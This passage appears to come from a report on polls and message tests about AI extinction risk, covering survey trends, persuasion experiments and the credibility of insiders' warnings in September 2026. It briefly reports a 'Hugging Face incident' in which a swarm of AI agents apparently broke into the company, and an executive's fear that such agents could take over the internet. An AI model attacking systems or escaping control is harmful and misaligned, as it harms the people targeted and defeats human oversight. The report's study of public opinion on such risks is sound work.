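Elon University's *Poll* (2025) compares experts' views with those of 1,005 US adults surveyed by the research firm SSRS in July 2025. The public was considerably more negative about what AI would do to people's curiosity, creativity and decision-making, and also more likely to answer "don't know", so it was not simply repeating the experts' pessimism. Because these questions were about human abilities, the comparison cannot show whether the public over- or underestimates the risk of extinction, about which experts themselves disagree.

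### Before and after September 2026

In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction, and the subject received heavy news coverage. If the warnings changed opinion, the share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast should have gone up. Earlier in the year, Fox News had asked registered voters about the use of AI, while Pew Research Center (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026) and YouGov (2026) had asked about its advance.

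| Date in 2026 | Source | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Fox News | about 60% | about 30% | 6% |
| 17–23 February | Pew Research Center | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| 9–11 May | YouGov | 71% | not given | 2% |
| 24–28 September | AP-NORC, in Ortutay and Sanders | 64% | 27% | 8% |

These figures show no rise, but they could miss a change of a few points because the questions and samples differ, and Pew let people say they were not sure, which 16% did. Quinnipiac's question about good and harm is a better guide because the same pollster repeated it. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points to 55%, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September it was 53%. Most Americans already expected more harm than good before the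 Hugging Face incident and the September warnings, and neither made an obvious difference to that view.

Worry about jobs probably explains part of the earlier change. In *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, McClain and Park (2026) link young people's rising concern to fears about their work. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to cut jobs had grown by 13 points in a year.

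Fear for human survival is harder to track because pollsters keep changing the question. YouGov's 46% in 2023 referred to AI ending the human race. In March 2026 YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, and 41% were concerned. Quinnipiac's 73% in September came from a question that used the milder words "could potentially threaten". The wording must explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. The share who were very concerned was 18% in 2023 and 38% in September 2026, and YouGov reported that month that concerns were "rising quickly".

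The Argument's finding that 6% of voters made AI a priority dates from before all of this, and is the figure most likely to have changed as a result. Jain compares AI with abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights in the United States, would be unpopular, but little in them showed how badly it would hurt Republicans until it happened. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that it will take a crisis to make AI matter to voters.

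### Party, religion and country

In 2023 a slightly larger share of Republicans than Democrats (6% to 3%) named AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, partly because so many Democrats named climate change. Democrats are now the more worried party. In Pew's survey of June 2026, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. Around the same time, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. The gap on that question was much wider in AP-NORC's poll in late September, at 76% to 54%. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

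President Trump has opposed slowing AI development, arguing that China would gain an advantage, so Republicans' answers to poll questions about the pace of AI may now partly reflect their views of him. Keeping AI under human control has not become partisan in the same way, and Labow found that similar shares of both parties called it a high priority.

Pollsters publish much less about how religious people view AI. Anyone who wants to know what churchgoers think would have to start from a survey like Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which polled 1,067 likely voters and recorded their religious affiliation. Rasmussen carried it out with the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, more than a year before the Hugging Face incident.

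People outside the United States are generally more positive about AI. In 34 of the 37 countries where Gallup asked, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Fear for the future tended to be greater in wealthy countries where many people use AI every day, a pattern Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). In a 32-country Ipsos survey published in 2026, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous.

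These surveys reveal little about whether people fear catastrophe. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* reports that 63% of American adults agreed with the Ipsos statement "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous." A person could agree because chatbots make mistakes. Somebody in Jakarta or São Paulo who enjoys using AI may still want a treaty on superintelligence, but a diplomat cannot learn that from these answers.

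### What a legislator can learn from a poll

A poll is most useful to a legislator when the question names both a policy and its downside. Quinnipiac asked whether companies developing AI should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 86% said yes and 9% said no. Wording is unlikely to explain a majority that large, and a legislator of either party can probably support such a rule without upsetting many voters.

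Stopping AI development gets much less support in polls. When Quinnipiac offered four views of what American AI companies should do, 30% of respondents chose stopping the development of powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% chose slowing down. CBS News also found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Support for a pause also depends on how pollsters describe it. In 2023 YouGov found 58% to 61% in favour of a pause on some AI research, depending on the version of the question. Rethink Priorities gave less prominence to the pause's famous supporters, included the opposing view, and found 51% in favour, still twice the share against.

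A legislator also can't assume that people will keep these opinions once opponents start to argue. Rethink Priorities warned that, because the subject is so new to most people, some answers may be "pseudo-opinions", which respondents make up on the spot when asked. The low priority that voters gave AI in June suggests that few would punish a legislator for ignoring it, at least until something goes wrong. Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither.

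Polls also don't measure how likely a catastrophe is. The people who answered Quinnipiac's question could not inspect a frontier model, and many had just spent a month hearing the same researchers and company insiders who testify to legislatures. If a committee heard those witnesses and then treated the 73% as further evidence that the witnesses are right, it would count some of the same testimony twice.

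## Which messages about extreme risk change minds in tests?

A poll records people's existing opinions, while a message test compares their reactions to different messages and so can help a campaigner decide what to say first. Some researchers let each person compare several messages and pick the most compelling one. Others show each person a single message chosen at random and then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment is the better guide to a message's effect, because people often misjudge what would persuade them. The best-known evidence that extinction is a poor subject for a campaign comes from a test in which people picked the most compelling message.

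### Jobs and children beat extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wanted to know which messages would make Americans act on AI, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 short messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they tested the messages on 1,063 people. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. This method, maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), prevents people from rating everything highly.

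Messages about jobs did best. Those about children also did well, and their scores varied least from one message to the next. Existential risk had the lowest average score of the six themes and came last or second to last in most demographic groups. Its best result was fourth place, among people aged 18 to 24.

Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance is unlikely to explain the ranking. It is less certain that three messages are enough to represent a theme. Mental health scored badly mainly because of one message, in which a user describes AI as a good therapist that made them doubt reality. Without that message, people picked the theme as best and worst about equally often. A differently worded message about extinction might also have scored better.

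MaxDiff also scores the 18 messages only relative to each other, so the top message may persuade nobody, or all 18 may persuade people, including the one ranked last. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected that worry to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

A larger British trial had a similar result for extinction. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, an organisation that studies social movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a blog post by a technology entrepreneur who supports AI safety, environmental harm scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index is relative to the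 highest-scoring harm. If so, a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of readers were willing to act, and the differences in actual willingness could be much smaller than they look.

Messages about jobs came first in the American test but did only moderately well in the British one. The difference could be due to the country or to the choice of subjects, since the American test included no environmental messages. Messages about extinction did worse than their rivals in both tests, but neither test establishes which subject is best.

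The blog post finds the same pattern in protests. About 300 people joined a London march in February 2026 organised by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction, while a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. This is weak evidence, because signing a petition takes much less time than joining a march, and the people in Pennsylvania were trying to stop a particular building.

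### What a frightening article does

Many people change their minds when they read about extinction without anything to compare it with. Johanna, then a master's student at the University of Oxford, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or to a control group. All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. The fear article covered only the dangers, the hope article stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

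The fear article raised people's estimates of existential risk the most and the hope article the least. Among those who read the fear article, 9% called the risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who called it extremely low was a third of the control group's. But readers found the fear article less credible than the others, which weakened its effect.

She also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Readers of each of the three articles supported this more than the control group did. Support was highest after the hope article, but the differences between the articles were not statistically significant. The results therefore don't support the claim, in an automatic summary beneath her Effective Altruism Forum post, that the hopeful appeal created greater support. Fear was the most effective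 at raising support for a six-month pause in some AI development. People who felt afraid as they read were more likely to support the pause, and people who felt hopeful were less likely to.

Each of the study's four groups had about 300 people, which is too few to measure small differences reliably. Suppose 50% of one group supports a policy and 55% of another does. The standard error of the difference is √(0.50 × 0.50/300 + 0.55 × 0.45/300), or about 4 percentage points, and the 95% margin is roughly twice that, 8 points. The true difference could be anything from 3 points in favour of the first message to 13 points in favour of the second, so the five-point lead may be chance. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 765 people in each group. The rise from 2% to 9% is less likely to be chance, because the same formula gives a margin of less than 4 points.

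Johanna warns that she tested too many things without robust hypotheses. A researcher who makes 20 comparisons where no real effect exists will, on average, get one result that looks significant. She also used only one article for each emotion, so something else about an article, such as its examples, could have produced the effect.

Other experiments suggest that length and detail matter. Brewer, Wilson and colleagues compared two one-sentence descriptions of AI, a "social progress" version and a "Pandora's box" version that mentioned the end of humanity. Support for developing AI was only slightly higher after the first (59%) than after the second (55%). Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference by themselves.

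An experiment on media framing published in 2025 used mock news articles of about 400 words and found larger effects. More than 3,000 Americans read an article about AI's benefits, an article about its risks, or only a brief definition. On seven-point scales, the article about risks lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points and raised the importance people attached to federal regulation by 0.21. The article about benefits made people more favorable toward AI but did not reduce their support for regulation, which suggests that people can want rules for AI even when they have not just read a warning. The article about risks described everyday harms such as surveillance and worse schooling, so the experiment does not show how people would respond to a warning of extinction.

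In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from real articles about catastrophic risks. They ran the study between January and May 2026 and questioned participants before and after the reading. Afterward, participants had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make AI safe. Their views on who is responsible for harm hardly changed. The data could not show whether their views on the possibility of people losing control of AI had changed or stayed the same. The researchers asked about control with different questions before and after, which may have made the answers harder to compare.

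Their main experiment bears on the complaint by Tucker, Dignum and Ericson that describing AI as though it had intentions hides the company responsible. Another 718 people read neutral texts about AI in either humanlike or plainer language. The wording made little or no difference to their answers, including on whom they would blame for harm, so replacing humanlike verbs in a press release is unlikely to change opinion much. However, the texts were general explanations rather than reports of an accident, and people read them only once, so years of headlines about AI "going rogue" could still have an effect.

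### Arguments, and an evening at Harvard

People who already take an interest in the danger can become more worried after hearing it argued at length. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions after that. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event.

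Eighty-nine people estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded, choosing from seven ranges. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, a move of only one range. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 people did not change their answer.

Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten who called themselves experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. Two people are too few to support a claim about experts, but the results for newcomers are consistent with the idea that an argument works best the first time someone hears it.

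This audience had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with "everyone dies" in its title. Before the talk, 93% already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, so agreement could not rise much. The survey had no control group, and people who have just applauded a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even when they answer anonymously. A union that invites Soares to address a meeting of members who came to discuss pay should not expect the same result.

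In Wilson's pilot study, 79 of 100 participants said that reading a text for about three minutes made them more concerned about catastrophic risks. He called this finding definitive, but 20 of the participants were his friends and family, and he had no control group. He also asked people how the text had changed their views instead of measuring their views before and after, so they could easily guess which answer the researcher wanted. Of his four texts, a story about gradual loss of control did best and an explanation of how AI systems take their goals too literally did worst, though the differences may be due to chance.

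*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* reports polls by the research project AI Impacts, which asked people for the probability that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, showed them one of eleven arguments and asked again. In the main poll of about 500 people, 65% gave the same answer, 20% gave a higher one and 15% gave a lower one. The average rose by about 1.3%.

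One of the eleven arguments was a control. The researchers introduced it as a reason to think that AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute a great deal to making music. People rated it the third most compelling, although it was among the worst at raising their estimates. This is a problem for any test that relies on people's own judgement of what is compelling, because they may be impressed by an argument without changing their minds. The problem also applies to the MaxDiff test, even though that method differs by making people choose between messages.

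The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. One reader of the results attributed this to the text putting the experts' figure at around 5%, which gave the many participants who had started higher a reason to lower theirs. Estimates also tended to fall in an early round in which AI Impacts printed counterarguments beneath each argument, with 21 people lowering theirs and seven raising them. Most message tests leave out the counterarguments that people would hear in a political campaign.

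### From present harms to the Hugging Face story

Engagious, an American research firm, ran the most detailed test of a whole sequence of messages. It used dial tests, in which members of a focus group turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each passage, and then discuss what they heard. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes the sessions, held with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July and 13 and 20 August 2026.

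The firm expected speakers to do best by starting with people's existing worries and using the credibility this earned to introduce catastrophic risk. The script that worked began with jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy. It then covered the Hugging Face incident, followed by future dangers: people using AI to cause catastrophic harm or to gain control over others, and AI threatening people by itself. It ended with regulation.

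In July, the script argued that catastrophe was worth worrying about by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Before the August sessions, the firm replaced those warnings with a plain account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" on both liberals and conservatives. Future dangers that had sounded like scaremongering now seemed plausible.

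This is the best available evidence that a real example helps, but it is much weaker than an experiment would provide. The firm did not randomly assign people to hear about Hugging Face or the three executives, and it changed other parts of the script at the same time. It replaced "AI is making people dumber", which had done poorly in July because users did not think it was happening to them, with "AI is dehumanizing", which did much better. The August script also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction. Any of these changes, or the news between July and August, could have made the audience more receptive. The firm's summary omits the scores and the number of participants, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error.

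Both August sessions took place before OpenAI published its full report and the outside investigators published theirs. Participants therefore reacted to a simple early version of the story, without the details that later let people blame the company, its security or the training of its models. They also heard it from a script written to persuade. An audience that hears the competing explanations might react less strongly.

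After hearing the August script, participants brought up films and television programmes, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and *Star Trek*. Engagious thinks these gave people a familiar reference point. Trippenbach and colleagues fear that such films make an AI takeover look like a problem for superheroes. Both could be right, because a film can help people imagine a danger and also give them a reason to dismiss it. The August audiences at least heard about a real break-in before they thought of the films.

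Support for rules did not depend on any of this. In July, when many participants were still unconvinced about catastrophe, they supported six policies anyway:

- testing of AI systems by the Department of Energy
- compulsory reports of worrying incidents
- a "kill switch" for use in a crisis
- stronger export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing
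- more say for citizens over data centres

Conservatives preferred specific measures like these to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government would enforce them competently. "Who's regulating the regulators?" one woman asked. Some conservative men worried that China would not hold back if the United States did, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

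The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll with more conventional methods, had a similar result. Voters preferred required safeguards both to no regulation and to a ban. The institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, presented most policies alongside the strongest objection to them and worded several questions in more than one way, and support persisted each time. A legislator who wants incident reporting may not need to persuade anybody about extinction first, but somebody who wants a halt to development probably does, since in Johanna's experiment fear was what raised support for a pause.

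Engagious also tested an optimistic script for the other side, and participants did not believe its promises about health, food and the economy. The arguments may be weak, but the firm was looking for a message in favour of safety, and an industry campaign with its own writers and budget might do better.

### Why extinction is hard to sell

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to the fear of death. According to terror management theory, a school of thought in social psychology, reminders of death make people anxious, and they defend themselves by pushing the reminder away and holding more tightly to what they already believe. A message that everyone will die may get attention and then provoke this reaction.

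In Johanna's experiment, far fewer readers insisted that the risk was tiny after reading a frightening article. A strong defence should have increased that number. People may still avoid thinking about the subject the next day, or avoid acting on it, and a survey taken straight after reading would miss this. The researchers acknowledge that they borrowed the theory from other fields and have no direct evidence that it applies to AI.

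People also underestimate exponential growth. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every six months, it will be about a thousand times greater in five years. Somebody who sees it quadruple in the first year and expects it to grow by the same amount every year will predict a factor of 16. That person may accept that AI is improving and still find a forecast of superintelligence absurd. This mistake probably hurts a detailed scenario more than a one-sentence warning, which people can understand without picturing the growth.

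The last explanation Trippenbach and colleagues give is that people engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives. Nearly everyone can imagine losing a job or a child, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. The researchers contrast AI takeover with the nuclear war in *The Day After*, a 1983 television film they credit with changing opinion. Its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the Second World War.

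Making a remote danger feel personal does not always change what people want done about it. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), people worked with an AI system to write a story about their own lives under a different policy on science funding or satellite security. Compared with reading an expert's text, this made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Attitudes to policy moved by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding. Perhaps people could see more easily what to do about an insecure satellite, but the experiment did not test that explanation, nor did it cover the risks of AI.

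Research on health campaigns offers a different explanation: a warning needs to come with a remedy. A smoker who hears about lung cancer has a reason to try to quit if she believes she can. If she thinks quitting is impossible, she can only manage her fear, and she may do that by changing the channel. On this view, extinction warnings fall short partly because speakers so often give them without offering a remedy.

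Johanna's results fit this idea quite well. People who felt more fear supported regulation more, and so did people who believed more strongly that it would work. That belief helps explain why the hope article did at least as well as the fear article. However, she measured the belief after people read the articles and did not assign it at random, so people who already liked regulation may have been more likely to say it works. The Engagious script also ended with remedies, but the firm did not test a version without them.

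Anger may be better than fear at getting people to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that anger was the only emotion that predicted action in Social Change Lab's trial. People direct anger at someone, such as the owner of a data centre. If the trial's finding holds up, a version of the Hugging Face story about OpenAI's decisions might bring in more signatures than one about ingenious machines, even if both make catastrophe seem equally plausible.

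### Can extinction do worst and still work?

Extinction came last in the MaxDiff test and the British trial, but the Engagious groups took it seriously once they had heard about Hugging Face. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies asked different questions. Trippenbach and colleagues asked which short message, on its own, would best get people to act. Engagious asked whether a long script had made a danger plausible. A woman might come to believe that AI could kill millions and still be quicker to sign a petition about her children's school.

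Both tests also took place before the Hugging Face incident, the MaxDiff test in October 2025 and the British trial in March 2026. The theory behind the MaxDiff study predicts that such an event would help warnings persuade people, because it gives them a reference point, as Hiroshima did for viewers in 1983. A break-in at a software company is a far weaker reference point. It killed nobody, and although it makes the early steps of the argument easier to picture, it adds little to the case for extinction.

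So the evidence favours starting with harms people already recognise, then telling the Hugging Face story, and then raising catastrophe together with a remedy. It does not show that every step is necessary. The Hugging Face story might work just as well as an opening, or the remedies might win the same support with no mention of catastrophe, since in July people backed them whether or not they worried about it. A researcher could test this by randomly assigning several thousand people to versions of the script that include or omit each part.

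A message's success with an audience is also no evidence that it is true. The argument about music impressed people as much as most of the real arguments did, and a vivid example of a break-in could make loss of control seem more likely than the facts justify.

### Who ran the tests, and what they left out

Many of the people who test these messages also want them to succeed.

| Test | People | Compared with | Who ran or paid for it |
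|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 | other messages | staff of the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, who want the public to act on AI |
| Johanna | 1,200 | a control group | an Oxford student, with money from Lightspeed Grants |
| Hou and colleagues, "Doomsday" packet | 97 | their own earlier answers | two American universities, with public research money |
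| Kestin and Soares | 89 | their own earlier answers | the evening's moderator and its speaker |
| Wilson | 100 | other texts, no control group | a supporter of a mass movement for AI safety |
| Engagious | not given | an earlier script | a research firm, with no sponsor named |

Having a stake in a result does not make the result wrong. Trippenbach and colleagues believe extinction is a real danger and had no obvious wish to see it rank last, although their paper's whole argument depends on that ranking. Hou and colleagues had the least at stake, and they found that a frightening text changed some views but not others.

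Secondhand accounts need particular care. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that the Seismic Foundation found public concern about loss of control had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. But Trippenbach, who works for the foundation, and his colleagues describe that concern as steady at around 60%. The two accounts cannot both be right if they refer to the same question, and a campaigner who had seen only the reported fall would overestimate how badly the warnings had failed.

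These researchers mostly questioned people immediately after they had read or heard the message. A reader who moves from "low" to "high" may move back within days, particularly if she hears from somebody who thinks the idea is silly. None of the six studies in the table reports questioning the same people again weeks later.

Most of the tests also measure attitudes or intentions rather than actions. After reading the fear or hope article, Johanna's participants were slightly more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information or talk about the risks within six months, but she did not check whether they did. The British trial came closest to measuring action by using a real petition for AI regulation, which more than a quarter of participants signed. But signing took only a click at the end of a survey that had just described at some length what AI might do to them,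 so it required much less of them than writing to a legislator or changing a vote would.

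## Who is believed when they warn of AI catastrophe?

Most people who hear a warning about AI cannot check it, so they judge the person who gives it. They can ask how much the speaker is in a position to know, what he stands to gain if others believe him, and what he stands to lose by speaking up. The potential loss matters because listeners learn nothing from a warning that someone would give whether or not he believed it. If only a believer would accept the loss, the warning is at least sincere, but it may still be wrong, since people also give up careers for mistaken beliefs.

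In September 2026 several people with very different interests gave similar warnings within a week.

### A resignation and a reply

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate against the pressure on the people doing it, though The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that he did not call it fake. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared what the race would lead it to do later.

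Coxon also wrote that executives and senior researchers express fear in private and choose more sensible-sounding words for the press. He is a good witness to that because he was there, but his claim that AI could kill everyone is a forecast. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, yet ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) introduced him as a former safety researcher. A viewer could easily conclude that his job had been to study the danger.

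Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team and did not resign, replied that Coxon was correct. He personally put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Hall said that no public relations team would have approved the reply. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that more senior employees are generally more worried. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) conceded that such warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise", but argued that it seems reckless to dismiss people who see models before the public does.

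Agreement among colleagues is weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached their views independently. Lambert (2026), an AI researcher outside the leading companies, argues in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that many of those companies' employees are out of touch, especially at Anthropic, and describes them as working with "a religious energy". He thinks Coxon acted in good faith and takes the risk of AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure seriously, but he considers complete extinction too improbable to be worth discussing. He expects human bottlenecks, and current models' weakness at intuition and creativity, to slow self-improvement. He also grants that the insiders have forecast AI's abilities better than he could have. That record is a reason to listen to them about what models will soon be able to do, but less of a reason to listen to them about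 whether those models will kill anyone, which nobody has a record of forecasting.

Four days after Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry must improve its models more slowly. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

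None of them proposed stopping. Altman said progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

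### Why this warning spread

Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within a day or so. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with two earlier resignations. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had come second to "shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, and his post drew about 1 million views in 48 hours, although he too warned that "the world is in peril". *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (Semafor, 2026) reported that he also described constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. Geoffrey Hinton, who is far better known than any of them, had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about risk.

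Lambert compares the earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. In his account, the Hugging Face incident and mathematical breakthroughs such as OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow had made people more receptive by September, and fear then helped the warning spread because it makes the simplest story. Coxon had also arranged an exclusive article with the *Wall Street Journal* before he posted, and Lambert suspects that he asked AI safety groups to spread the news. Lambert sees no conspiracy in this, mainly because nobody involved seems to have expected so large a response.

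Lichtenberg puts more weight on data centres. A majority came to oppose them in February and March 2026, and by September 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey disagreed that building them rapidly is a good thing. People already angry with the industry may have been readier to believe someone who had quit it.

Sharma left Anthropic with a similar message in February, so the company's reputation for caution cannot explain why Coxon's post spread further. By September, the Hugging Face break-in had happened and opposition to data centres had hardened. Coxon also had a senior colleague publicly confirm his account within hours, which Sharma did not. Only one post has spread this far, so nobody can say which of these differences mattered most.

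Some of it may have been luck. Lichtenberg cites research on information cascades, in which people copy others because the crowd seems to know more than they do. Suppose people start undecided about a claim, each has a private hunch that is right two times out of three, and each can see what earlier people decided. The first two endorse the claim. The third has a hunch against it, but she infers that the first two had hunches in favour. The odds are still 2 to 1 that the claim is true, so she endorses it too. Everyone after her reasons the same way, so even a million endorsements would carry no more information than the first two.

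A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no reason to think he is more likely than Sharma to be right. It also doesn't show that his readers believed him. A view on X means only that the post appeared on somebody's screen, and American polls from late September show no clear rise in the share of people who think AI is moving too fast.

### The suspicion of hype

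Coxon had told his readers, "This is not a marketing stunt." He was answering an old suspicion that takes two forms. The first is that warnings of doom advertise the product, because investors will pay for a machine powerful enough to end the world. In January, Quartz read an earlier Amodei essay on AI's dangers as partly a "positioning statement". The second is that large companies want rules that small rivals cannot afford to follow. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick.

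The advertising theory fits a chief executive's essay much better than it fits Hubinger's reply. A company trying to impress investors would be unlikely to have its own alignment lead announce, ten weeks before its shares began trading, that it had no plan for controlling what it was building. A critic can answer that even this helped, because investors hear "dangerous" as "powerful", but by that reasoning nothing an employee said could count against the theory.

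The charge of profiting fits Coxon even less well. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. Fortune (2026) argued that this shields him from the charge, which is mostly right, but he still owns shares in OpenAI. If frightening people makes AI companies more valuable, he gains a little, and if it leads to strict regulation, he loses. He also became famous, which some people would accept in place of money, although Lambert judges that he had no idea what was coming.

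The regulatory version doesn't require anyone to be lying. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but finds that his proposals would all benefit Anthropic and that his fear comes second to his commercial ambitions: "He is not worried enough to delay going public." Karpf adds that nobody can read Amodei's essay neutrally, and that readers see either a responsible leader or a salesman depending on whether they already trust him.

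Karpf objects most to the proposal that outside evaluators should work inside each company with an employee's access. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose fines, while an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's engineers for a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there. This is an objection to the remedy, not to the warning. A legislator who shares Karpf's suspicion could still want evaluators, but have a public body appoint and pay them.

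The prospectus for Anthropic's share sale also acknowledges existential risks, according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI*. Companies that sell shares have a legal reason to disclose anything that might go wrong, so the passage could reflect legal caution as easily as sincere concern.

### Companies that warn and keep building

For many listeners, the most obvious reason to doubt AI companies' warnings is that the companies keep building what they say could kill everyone. The usual defence is that they face a prisoner's dilemma, the term Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to them in July. Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race. Each can win the market by racing if its rival slows down, and will lose the market by slowing down if its rival races. Each does better by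 racing whatever its rival does, so both race despite preferring to slow down together.

On this account, a terrified company and a cynical one would behave the same way, so Anthropic's decision to keep building is weak evidence of what its leaders believe. Their attitude to rules that would also bind their rivals is more informative, because such rules would remove competition as an excuse. Their record on such rules is mixed. In July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, and both Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. It did not yet commit anyone to anything. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the signatories wanted the option to slow down later. In September, Anthropic's head of public policy went further and called for a national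 law with the power to block unsafe models.

However, when a campaigner invited the heads of the leading American AI companies to sign a 2025 statement against building superintelligence, none of them did. Several had signed the 2023 extinction statement, which committed them to nothing specific. A chief executive could fear extinction and still think a ban would make it more likely by giving the lead to someone worse. Amodei (2026) takes roughly this position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling a pause on AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. In June, Dawn reported, Anthropic had argued that a pause by one company would do little except change which company was in front.

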